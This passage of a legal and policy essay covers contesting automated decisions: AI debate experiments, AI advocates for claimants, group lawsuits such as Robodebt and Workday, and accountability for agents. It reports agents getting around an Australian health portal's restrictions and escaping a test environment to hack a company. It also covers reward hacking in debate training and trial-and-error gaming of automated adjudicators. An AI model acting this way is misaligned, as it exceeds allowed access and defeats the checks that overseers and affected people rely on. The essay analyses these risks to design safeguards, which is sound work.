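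Later that year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. On these tasks the judge could often see everything the debaters saw, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the earlier gain therefore probably came from the debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked.

Both teams also tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges did worse with consultancy than with debate when the adviser was assigned the wrong answer half the time. In an earlier study with human advisers, judges made many of their mistakes because advisers obscured the relevant evidence. A reviewer who reads only the department's account of a refusal is in much the same position as those judges.

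*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more precise idea of when debate works. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, and a weaker one judged the solutions. Adding a critic improved the judge's score in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule about when a critic helps. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so the claimant's advocate might achieve nearly as much with one good critique as with a long exchange.

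*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a mistaken view. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a session with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

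This result favors debate, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. Combining several judges' votes and giving confident judges more weight raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while letting judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve it. A tribunal that used AI advocates might therefore be better off having its members vote separately.

AI judges mostly gained little from the debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may have been due to chance. The department shouldn't assume it can replace the human adjudicator with a cheaper model and keep the benefit of the debate.

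### Winning the judge over

Debate helps only if the more accurate side is usually the more convincing one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry. AI systems and people tried to change strangers' opinions on British policy questions in text conversations. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. In another experiment, it raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers.

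The policy questions had no agreed right answer, so the study doesn't show that AI persuaded people of falsehoods. The listeners also heard only one side, but so does an adjudicator who mostly sees the advocate's letter. That adjudicator could be convinced without learning any more about the claimant's lungs.

Much of the advantage came from volume. AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

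Length also caused trouble in debate training. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model learned to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. In early trials, however, the critic won almost every time by writing more. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which they admit can leave too little room for a careful argument. An explanation of how three illnesses combine, for example, might well need more than 150 words.

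An advocate facing an automated adjudicator could also win by trial and error. Suppose each rewording of an appeal has a 2% chance of making the model reverse a correct refusal. If the attempts are independent, an advocate that can test 100 versions in private has an 87% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The department could prevent this by using a different model to decide the appeal, one the advocate can't query beforehand. It could also ask for a list of alleged errors with page numbers, so that someone can check each one separately from the prose.

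### Conditions for a fair contest

The experiments mostly put the same model on both sides, so the debaters are equally capable. In practice, the department might run a frontier model while the claimant uses a free app. A public body could give every claimant the use of an AI advocate at least as capable as the deciding system, much as some countries pay for lawyers.

The advocate also needs the same records, including the instructions the department gave its model. If these are confidential, the advocate may have to keep them from its own client, as special advocates do with secret evidence. But debate seems to help most when a debater knows something the judge doesn't, which gives the claimant an advantage because she knows how far she can walk on a bad day. Khan's judges could rely on quotations from a real story, but somebody would have to check the claimant's account against other evidence.

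Using one developer's model on both sides makes the sides equal but leaves the advocate less independent. The advocate would probably share the deciding model's medical misjudgments. The developer might also earn far more from the department than from claimants, and could instruct the advocate to discourage appeals. To guard against that, the developer could publish the advocate's instructions and prove that it used them, through the same commitments the department would use for its own model.

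A human lawyer must keep her client's secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, but she may not lie to the court. An AI advocate needs similar rules. If it finds a note about a hiking holiday in the claimant's file, it should ask her about the note before deciding what to argue. It shouldn't report her to the department or invent an innocent explanation. Instructing the advocate to be loyal may not make it argue equally well for every client. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive when defending a position that matches their prior answer. If the advocate's model would also have refused the claim, it may argue her case less effectively.

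Whoever pays for the advocate can influence it. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Power to the Patients* reports that Claimable's service now covers refusals of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. A drug's manufacturer gains from every successful appeal for that drug, so it would have good reason to pay the $50 fee, and the patient might then not be told that a cheaper treatment would work equally well for her. An advocate that took a share of the award would have an incentive to favor easy cases. Paying advocates a fixed fee from a central fund, as researchers did with the Indian factory auditors, would avoid both problems.

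### When everyone appeals

Inexpensive AI advocates could also overwhelm the people who hear appeals. In the earlier example, 4,000 of 80,000 refusals are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly reverse 10% of correct refusals. The table compares the original pattern of appeals with two others. In the first, software appeals every refusal. In the second, advocates appeal only when they find a specific fault, which they do in 60% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones.

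| Who appeals | Appeals | Errors fixed | Errors created |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% of wrongly refused claimants, 10% of others | 9,200 | 960 | 760 |
| Everyone | 80,000 | 2,400 | 7,600 |
| Those whose advocate finds a fault | 6,200 | 1,440 | 380 |

If everyone appealed, the department would need about 480 doctors just to read the files, and their reviews would do more harm than good. Advocates that screened cases would correct more errors than the original pattern of appeals, with fewer appeals. But even a correctly refused claimant has a 10% chance of winning, so a completely loyal advocate would file her appeal. A filing fee would discourage weak appeals, but also strong appeals from poor people.

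A deployer flooded with automated letters will probably automate its replies. In Rogin, Mufson and Immell's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, the law professor Jennifer Oliva predicts an "AI arms race" and doubts that patients can win it, because insurers have more money. She also fears that insurers could use AI to identify people who are unlikely to appeal and deny their claims. Making appeals easy for everyone would weaken that strategy, which is a good reason to tolerate some flooding. In WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*, Claimable representative Bokhari replies that insurers used AI against patients first, and that a human with the right medical specialty must review these appeals. This requirement protects patients only if the specialist has time to read the appeals.

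### Whether the claimant has been heard

Suppose the AI advocate wins by showing, from 400 test cases, that the model underestimates fatigue in people who have both lung disease and arthritis. The claimant gets her benefit, though she couldn't have followed the statistics. Clients of human lawyers often can't follow the arguments made for them either, but people still accept that the court heard them.

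Clients usually know what their lawyer is claiming about them. A claimant with an AI advocate can likewise understand "the model underestimates how tired you get" and object if it isn't true of her. The advocate should therefore put its main claims in plain words and get her agreement before it files anything. She should also be able to add her own statement, which the advocate may not reword, because its version might be more persuasive but less accurate about her life.

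The reply an affected person receives matters as much as the argument made for her, particularly if she loses. If an automated adjudicator sends 40 pages of analysis to her AI advocate and she learns only that the refusal stands, she has had no reply herself. An official could read her statement and answer the points in it, even if the official couldn't match either system's medical analysis.

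## Collective and representative challenges

An AI advocate with only the claimant's file could not show that the model underestimates fatigue, because one refusal can't reveal a pattern. An organisation that can compare many refusals might be able to, because people can measure rates of error and bias across a group without understanding the model.

### Measuring an error rate

Imagine that a claimants' association gets a court to order specialists to re-examine 200 refusals by another benefits department, chosen at random. The specialists find that 40 of them were wrong, so the estimated error rate, p, is 20%. A different 200 refusals would have given a slightly different figure. For a sample of size n, the usual margin of error is

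$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx 0.055$$

The true rate is therefore very likely between 14.5% and 25.5%. If the department refuses 80,000 claims a year, it wrongly refuses between about 11,600 and 20,400 of them. The sample has to be random, because members who complained to the association probably have stronger cases than average.

Showing bias takes more cases, because the association has to compare two rates. If specialists find 25 errors in 100 refusals of people over 50 and 15 in 100 refusals of younger people, the gap is 10 points. But the margin of error is about 11 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 400 people in each group and the same rates, the margin would be about 5.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

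All of this depends on someone being able to tell which refusals were wrong. Sometimes the parties can agree on the facts, such as what a payslip shows. Later events sometimes settle the question, but a refusal can prevent those events, as when a bank turns away an applicant and never learns whether they would have repaid the loan.

The problem is worst when the system is better than the available reviewers. If ordinary doctors who misjudge 12 claims in 100 had re-examined the 200 refusals, they would have called some correct refusals wrong and missed some real errors. Their 40 reported errors would suggest a true error rate of about 10.5% rather than 20%, since (0.20 − 0.12) / (0.88 − 0.12) ≈ 0.105. The association could make this correction only if it knew how often the doctors were wrong, and measuring that requires a more accurate standard than the doctors.

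A group can make more progress with a discrimination claim, because it can compare rejection rates without deciding who deserved the job or the benefit. But if the deployer replies that the gap reflects real differences in qualifications, someone has to judge those qualifications.

### Legal routes for groups

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation active in data protection to complain to the authority or go to court on their behalf. Member states may also let such organisations act without authorisation, though not to claim compensation under that article. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that an organisation acting without authorisation need not identify a particular person harmed by the breach. In 2024 it accepted that a failure to inform people properly can be grounds for such a case. An association could probably use this route to challenge a department's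 standard explanation letter on behalf of everyone who receives it.

The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved bodies sue traders on behalf of consumers when the traders break certain EU laws, including the GDPR. A body seeking to stop a practice doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the trader was careless. Approved bodies can also seek compensation, and the court can order the trader to disclose evidence. The directive is useful to a bank's customers but not to benefit claimants, because a benefits department generally isn't a trader.

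In an American class action for damages, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, and the others are included unless they opt out. In a collective action, which federal age discrimination law uses, people have to opt in. In both, the court must decide whether the members' claims have enough in common to be heard together.

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms such as Uber to inform and consult the representatives of the people who work through them before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with the representatives' involvement. The representatives can bring in an expert. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for the expert, within reason. A driver who doesn't understand a scoring system can therefore rely on someone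 who does and who can look at everyone's scores.

Most workers can't use these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania also met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Until a country implements the directive, its workers generally can't enforce it against a private platform. The Commission can sue governments that miss the deadline, but this may take years.

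### SyRI and Robodebt

In the Netherlands, civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged SyRI, a system that combined government data about people to flag those at higher risk of committing benefit or tax fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the judges couldn't check its account of how the system worked. The government also did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation violated the right to private life because it was not transparent and verifiable enough. The government did not appeal.

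The challengers never had to show that SyRI was wrong about anyone, and the secrecy that would have defeated an individual's challenge became their best argument. It is less clear how the ruling would apply to a department that disclosed everything it had about a frontier model. Judges still couldn't verify the model's reasoning, but the department could say it had hidden nothing and offer its test results instead.

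In the Robodebt class action against the Australian government, the Federal Court found that the government had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging people's income. The government conceded this. The flaw affected every such debt in the same way, so nobody needed to sample cases or explain the software. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government withdrew about A$1.76 billion in debts and promised to refund about A$751 million it had already collected.

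The government agreed to the first settlement in November 2020 without admitting liability, and a judge approved it the following June. A public inquiry later uncovered evidence about what ministers and officials had known. The lawyers challenged the settlement, and the court eventually set it aside. In June 2026, Beach approved a new one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It provides A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), or an average of about A$3,800 each.

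### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and got none of them. One man's rejections could have many explanations. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let him invite other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that Workday's system either has an unlawful effect on older applicants or does not, so "their claims rise and fall together". More than 15,000 people have joined.

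In September 2026 the plaintiffs in the Workday case asked the judge to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. They argued that individual lawsuits would be unrealistic because the case is so expensive and complex (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they alleged that the rejection rate for Black applicants was more than 18 standard deviations from what one would expect by chance, and the rate for women more than 15. Many rejections also arrived at night or at weekends, which suggests that no person had read the applications.

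A gap of 18 standard deviations practically rules out chance, but the gap can still be small. If a system assessed two groups of 500,000 applicants each and rejected 80% of one and 81.5% of the other, the difference would be about 19 standard deviations. The plaintiffs also have to show that Workday's tools caused the gap.

Workday disputes this, and on 10 November asked the judge to refuse to certify the class and to break up the age group. It mainly argues that employers configure the software differently and make their own hiring decisions. It also argues that no evidence shows its tools scored most of the people who joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data it had to hand over contain no ages. If that is right, it exposes a practical weakness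 of the statistical approach, since nobody can calculate a rejection rate by age unless applicants' ages are recorded or can be reliably inferred.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from employers that had turned on the disputed features as from those that had not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most people who join such a lawsuit have been rejected, so one would expect them to report rejections from both groups. Comparing all applicants at both kinds of employer would be more informative.

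The judge has scheduled a hearing for March 2027. If she breaks up the group claiming age discrimination, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). But each would again have little evidence except a list of rejections.

### Lawsuits against American health insurers

UnitedHealth faces a proposed class action over nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of rehabilitation she will need. The plaintiffs allege that the company used these predictions to stop paying for care too early. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

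*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, corrects a widely shared claim that the AI tool in the lawsuit is wrong 90% of the time. The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. A random sample of 200 denials would be much better evidence of the overall error rate.

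So far, the case has depended more on UnitedHealth's promises than on the tool's accuracy. In February 2025 the judge allowed claims that the company had broken contracts describing how it would make coverage decisions. A patient could win such a claim by proving that the company promised a decision by medical staff but let software make it, even if the software's decision was correct. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. By October the case was moving towards a decision on class certification.

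Humana faces a similar lawsuit over the same tool. Cigna patients are suing over a different system, which allegedly let the company's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that they asked for a class of 3 million people on 30 October 2026. Their complaint about speed doesn't require anyone to explain the software either, because a doctor can't review a medical claim in one second.

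### What a group remedy can miss

A group can win its case while one member's wrong refusal stays in place. The SyRI ruling stopped the system but didn't reopen the cases of people the system had flagged. In the second Robodebt settlement, group members who did not register by 6 March 2026 could not claim compensation, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The original class had about 648,000 members, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021), so most of them probably got nothing from the second settlement. Some may have lost little, but others may have missed the notice or been too ill to deal with it.

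Organisations also choose which cases to bring. A charity with money for one lawsuit will sensibly pick a fault that affects many people and is easy to prove. A claimant with a rare combination of three illnesses may find no organisation willing to take the case. Lawyers and investors who fund a case for a share of the proceeds have even more reason to prefer large groups with large losses.

Settlements can end scrutiny before anyone knows what went wrong. Robodebt's first settlement came before the most damaging evidence emerged, and the case might have stayed closed without the public inquiry. If UnitedHealth settled before trial, patients might be paid sooner, but the public might never see the documents about how the company built and used its tool.

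### Reopening every affected case

These are good reasons to combine group findings with individual remedies. After a finding against it, a deployer could be required to reopen every affected case without waiting for people to apply. The Australian government was able to do something like this when it withdrew the unlawful debts, because its records showed which of them relied on averaging. This is harder with a statistical finding about a frontier model. The specialists know that about 20% of the refusals are wrong, but they can't identify the wrong ones outside their sample.

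The finding still shows where human review is worthwhile. The reviewers in the earlier illustration would introduce more errors than they fixed if they reviewed every refusal by a model that is wrong 5% of the time, but they would reduce errors in a group with a 20% error rate.

The department could do better by using a corrected model to sort the cases first. In a hypothetical group of 3,000 refused claimants with both lung disease and arthritis, 600 refusals are wrong. The department corrects the model's treatment of fatigue and runs all 3,000 files again. The result changes for 700 people, and specialists who examine them find that 500 qualify. That leaves 100 wrong refusals among the other 2,300, or about 4%. At that rate, having ordinary doctors review all 2,300 would not improve matters.

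The claimant could be one of those 100, so she should keep her own right to appeal and submit new evidence, whatever the group has won or agreed to. The department should also tell her about the finding, because she may not know that a refusal like hers is unusually likely to be wrong. A court approving a settlement could require the department to publish the specialists' results and to repeat the random sample every year to check whether the correction worked or the model now makes different mistakes.

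## Rights against agents that act continuously

When lawmakers created the rights to explanation, review and challenge, they had in mind a single decision, which one deployer makes at one moment and the person affected can then dispute. These rights fit badly when an agent, meaning an AI system that takes many actions over time with little human direction, leaves a person without a benefit that nobody ever refused. A court cannot order a department to reopen its refusals if the department has not refused anyone.

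Article 22 of the GDPR applies to "a decision", and *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the existence of a decision as the first of Article 22's four conditions. Contestability, as Huang and Grote define it, also requires a decision that the deployer could revoke.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how well four kinds of system fit a standard record of a decision. A rule-based system fills five of the record's six parts almost automatically. A group of agents fills none of them completely, because the decision, evidence and responsibility are spread across several agents. Solozobov reached this result by analysing his own scheme and did not test real systems.

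### A benefit that lapses without a refusal

Suppose the department had granted the claimant's benefit for one year and let an agent manage her file. The agent chooses which records to request, when to write to her and what to flag. If it gathers enough medical evidence by 31 December, it passes the file to an official, who decides on renewal. This is how the benefit could end instead:

| Month | What happens | What the department could explain | What a reviewer could put right | A decision under Article 22? |
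|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | The agent requests records from her family doctor but not her lung specialist | Which records it requested | Request the missing ones | No |
| May | It flags that she may have recovered, which blocks an automatic extension | The flag and the three-year-old note behind it | Remove the flag | Arguable |
| August | It writes to her home for a new lung test while she is in hospital | The date, address and deadline | Extend the deadline | Probably not |
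| September | It asks the hospital's agent for the test, but that agent searches the wrong month | The messages between the agents | Ask again | No |
| December | Payment software stops paying because the file contains no renewal | The expiry rule and what was missing | Restart the payments | Disputed |

The claimant could contest each of these steps with simple facts, such as the dates of her hospital stay. But she had no reason to ask about any of them until the payments stopped.

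Her best argument under Article 22 concerns December. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a decision about a social benefit granted by law as an example of a decision with legal effects. The department would therefore have to argue that nobody decided anything and the award reached its end date. She could reply that under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure", and that the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in the SCHUFA case to avoid a gap in protection. Her reply seems stronger, since the agent's earlier choices determined whether there was any evidence to support a renewal. Administrative law in some countries would also help her, because it treats an authority's silence after a deadline as a refusal that people can appeal.

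The flag in May is harder to classify. In the SyRI case, the Dutch court accepted that submitting a risk report about someone had a significant effect on that person, but not a legal one. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court left open whether this met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision. The claimant could argue that the payment software relied strongly on the flag, much as lenders relied on SCHUFA's scores.

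The department might also point out that officials decide every renewal. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale note in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) that a process with several stages may be automated for only some people. Here officials decide on every file they receive, but the agent determines which files those are, and they never received hers.

If there is no decision, the claimant can also lose her right to an explanation. In Britain, the right to information about a system's logic now covers only significant automated decisions, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025). Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) explains that the regulator's January 2026 report on agents says they must fit into existing data protection law. ICO (2026) has promised dedicated guidance. In the EU, she could still request her personal data, which should include the flag. The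 Court of Justice also held in *Pankki S* (2023) that a bank customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data.

### Notice to people who never dealt with the agent

An agent may also use data about people who have no contact with the department, such as a sister described in a doctor's letter as the claimant's carer. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* calls this "invisible processing" when people don't know about it, and warns that it could prevent them from using their rights. The GDPR generally requires a deployer that obtains someone's data from another source to notify that person within a month. But it makes an exception where notice would take disproportionate effort, and a deployer whose agent handles data about thousands of outsiders would be tempted to rely on that exception.

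Notice can fail even when the affected party is a government. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics and opened non-public files. OpenAI notified the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said it found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* mentions aggregate statistics and internal file names. If the files had been about individual patients, those patients would probably have found out even later than the government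 did.

A useful notice can be short. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, suggest that an outsider may need to know only what the agent did that involved her, what authority it had, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. She also needs a reference number for the action so she can tell the organisation what she is disputing.

### Records that outsiders can check

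Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it specifies the minimum contents of those logs only for remote biometric identification. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That could be too short for the claimant, because by December the department might have deleted the entries from February and May. These duties don't apply to benefit systems until December 2027.

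Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why a log may not be enough. Auditors must first establish which policy a claim refers to, which actions and dates it covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records and how to reach a verdict. Suppose the department claims that its agent gave everyone 28 days' warning before a benefit lapsed. One proven exception would refute this. To support it, the department would need a complete list of lapses and, for each one, proof from someone other than the agent, such as a postal company, that the warning was given. If records are missing and nobody has found an exception, the claim is undecidable. Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered the agent's log, but not that the log is complete.

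A long log does not make up for a missing detail. If the agent logged that it sent the August letter but not where, nobody could tell from the log whether the claimant could have received it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that leaving one required field out of the records can make a rule impossible to check, however many events they contain. The need for speed does little to justify sparse logs, because in the paper's tests, checking each action before it happened and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

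With a good enough log, an investigator could read back what happened over the year, or run the agent again with one thing changed. A rerun could show whether the claimant would have kept her benefit if the hospital's agent had searched the right month. The department must have kept the model version, its instructions and every reply the agent received, because the hospital's agent might answer differently today. But Solozobov warns that records sufficient to reproduce a decision may not show whether the process was appropriate. The reasons the agent wrote down at each step also may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

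Reconstructing what happened can also take a huge amount of work when many agents are involved. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that many of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Asianet Newsable reports. Anyone investigating such an incident has to work out what each agent did and what the agents told one another. If 50 agents each exchanged 20 messages a day, they would produce 250,000 messages in 250 working days. At one minute per message, one person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to read them all. One claimant's case would involve far fewer messages, but she would still need a short timeline with each item linked to the log entry behind it.

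### Treating many small acts as one

Checking each step separately can make an agent look better than it is. If the agent takes 20 steps on a file in a year and gets each one right 99% of the time, about 18% of files will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99²⁰, assuming mistakes are independent). Most of these mistakes may be harmless, but the department could truthfully report 99% accuracy while many benefits wrongly lapsed.

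Researchers who test agents face a similar problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) reviews work that checks the outcome of many steps, not just the final response. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that explanations must cover an agent's whole course of action, including why it called on other agents, involved people or changed its approach.

Developers can connect related actions by giving them a common label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging each task with an identifier for the overall workflow and another for the task that triggered it. But developers decide what counts as a workflow, and they might treat medical records, letters and payments as three separate workflows.

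The law could instead treat the loss of a benefit as one decision, made up of everything the agent did or failed to do since the last award that contributed to the loss. The time limit for a challenge would run from the day the claimant learned that her benefit had stopped, so she couldn't lose her rights by missing the August letter. The department would have to answer for a whole year of activity, but it could keep the work manageable by sending her the timeline and asking which steps she disputes.

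### Pausing and undoing

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, to see which controls they described clearly:

| Control | Documents that clearly describe it |
|---|---:|
| Monitoring or a record of actions | 37 |
| A checkpoint before an important action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

One researcher did most of the coding, and developers may have controls they don't describe publicly. Still, the figures suggest that designers have given much more thought to recording what agents do than to correcting it.

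The department can restart the claimant's payments and pay what it owes her, but it can't reverse an eviction in the meantime, and it may not be able to recall the flag from other offices that copied it. She would be better off if she could pause the lapse while someone investigated. Suppose the benefit is €900 a month and the investigation takes two months. A pause costs the department up to €1,800 if she no longer qualifies, whereas if she does qualify, the lack of a pause leaves her without €1,800 that she may need for rent. The department can bear that risk much more easily than she can. It should pause only the lapse, though, because stopping the agent would also stop it collecting the evidence she needs.

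### Who answers when several agents interact

In September, the department's agent relied on a wrong answer from the hospital's agent, so each organisation could blame the other. The ICO says that agents are not legal entities and that the organisations using them remain responsible. Neither organisation can therefore blame the software, but the claimant still can't tell from this whom to complain to.

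*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assigning accountability to particular roles beforehand, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards. It also recommends giving each running copy of an agent a lasting identifier. If the department runs 50 copies of the same agent, the identifier would show which one contacted the hospital. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes logging every handoff between agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives responsibility for keeping the agents' records consistent to whoever operates the software that coordinates them. This works within the department but not between the department and the hospital, because neither coordinates the other's agent.

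The simplest rule for the claimant would make the department responsible to her for the lapse, whichever agent caused it. The department could then use the identifiers and logs to recover its costs from the hospital, and she wouldn't have to wait for that dispute to end.

### Three proposed answers and their costs

Lawmakers could require regular reviews of outcomes, make agents stop for a formal decision above some threshold, or hold deployers strictly liable for the harm their agents cause. Any of these could replace investigating every chain of actions.

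| Proposal | Cost to the affected person | Cost to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Review of outcomes at intervals | She may wait months, and the reviewers may never look at her case | Specialists' time for each sample |
| Threshold for a formal decision | She may have no remedy for acts below the threshold | Delay and staff time for every act above it |
| Strict liability | She must prove her loss, is paid late and may get no explanation | Compensation even for mistakes it couldn't have prevented |

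Specialists could review a random sample of lapsed awards every six months to show the department how often benefits lapse by mistake. A high error rate could support a group claim. But someone who loses her benefit the day after a review might wait six months for the next one.

The ICO describes an agent that may buy things up to a set amount and must ask permission to spend more. The department could forbid its agent to let any payment fall or stop without a formal decision, which would give the claimant notice, reasons and something to appeal. The limit has to cover the total effect, or the agent could make ten deductions of €40 under a €50 limit. A well-placed limit also keeps the workload manageable. If 5% of 120,000 awards were about to lapse each year, officials would have 6,000 decisions to make. At half an hour each, that is work for about two full-time staff. Requiring approval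 for all 20 steps on every file would mean 2.4 million approvals, and officials would soon stop reading them.

Article 82 of the GDPR currently gives compensation only for breaches of the regulation, and a deployer can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible. Under strict liability, the claimant wouldn't have to show which agent made the mistake or why, but she would still have to prove that she had remained entitled to the benefit. That may be the medical question on which the system is more accurate than her doctor. If only one in ten people with a valid claim sued, the department would pay for only about a tenth of the harm and would have less reason to prevent the rest.

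For a benefit that people live on, the threshold seems the best starting point, because it can prevent the loss. The department could then check regular samples of acts below the threshold for harm. But it shouldn't rely on the agent to obey the threshold, since the agent in the Australian incident found a way around the portal's restrictions. The department could set the payment software to stop a payment only after receiving the reference number of a formal decision from a system the agent can't alter. Strict liability would be most useful when an agent gets past such controls, because the injured person may then have had no notice and no decision to challenge.
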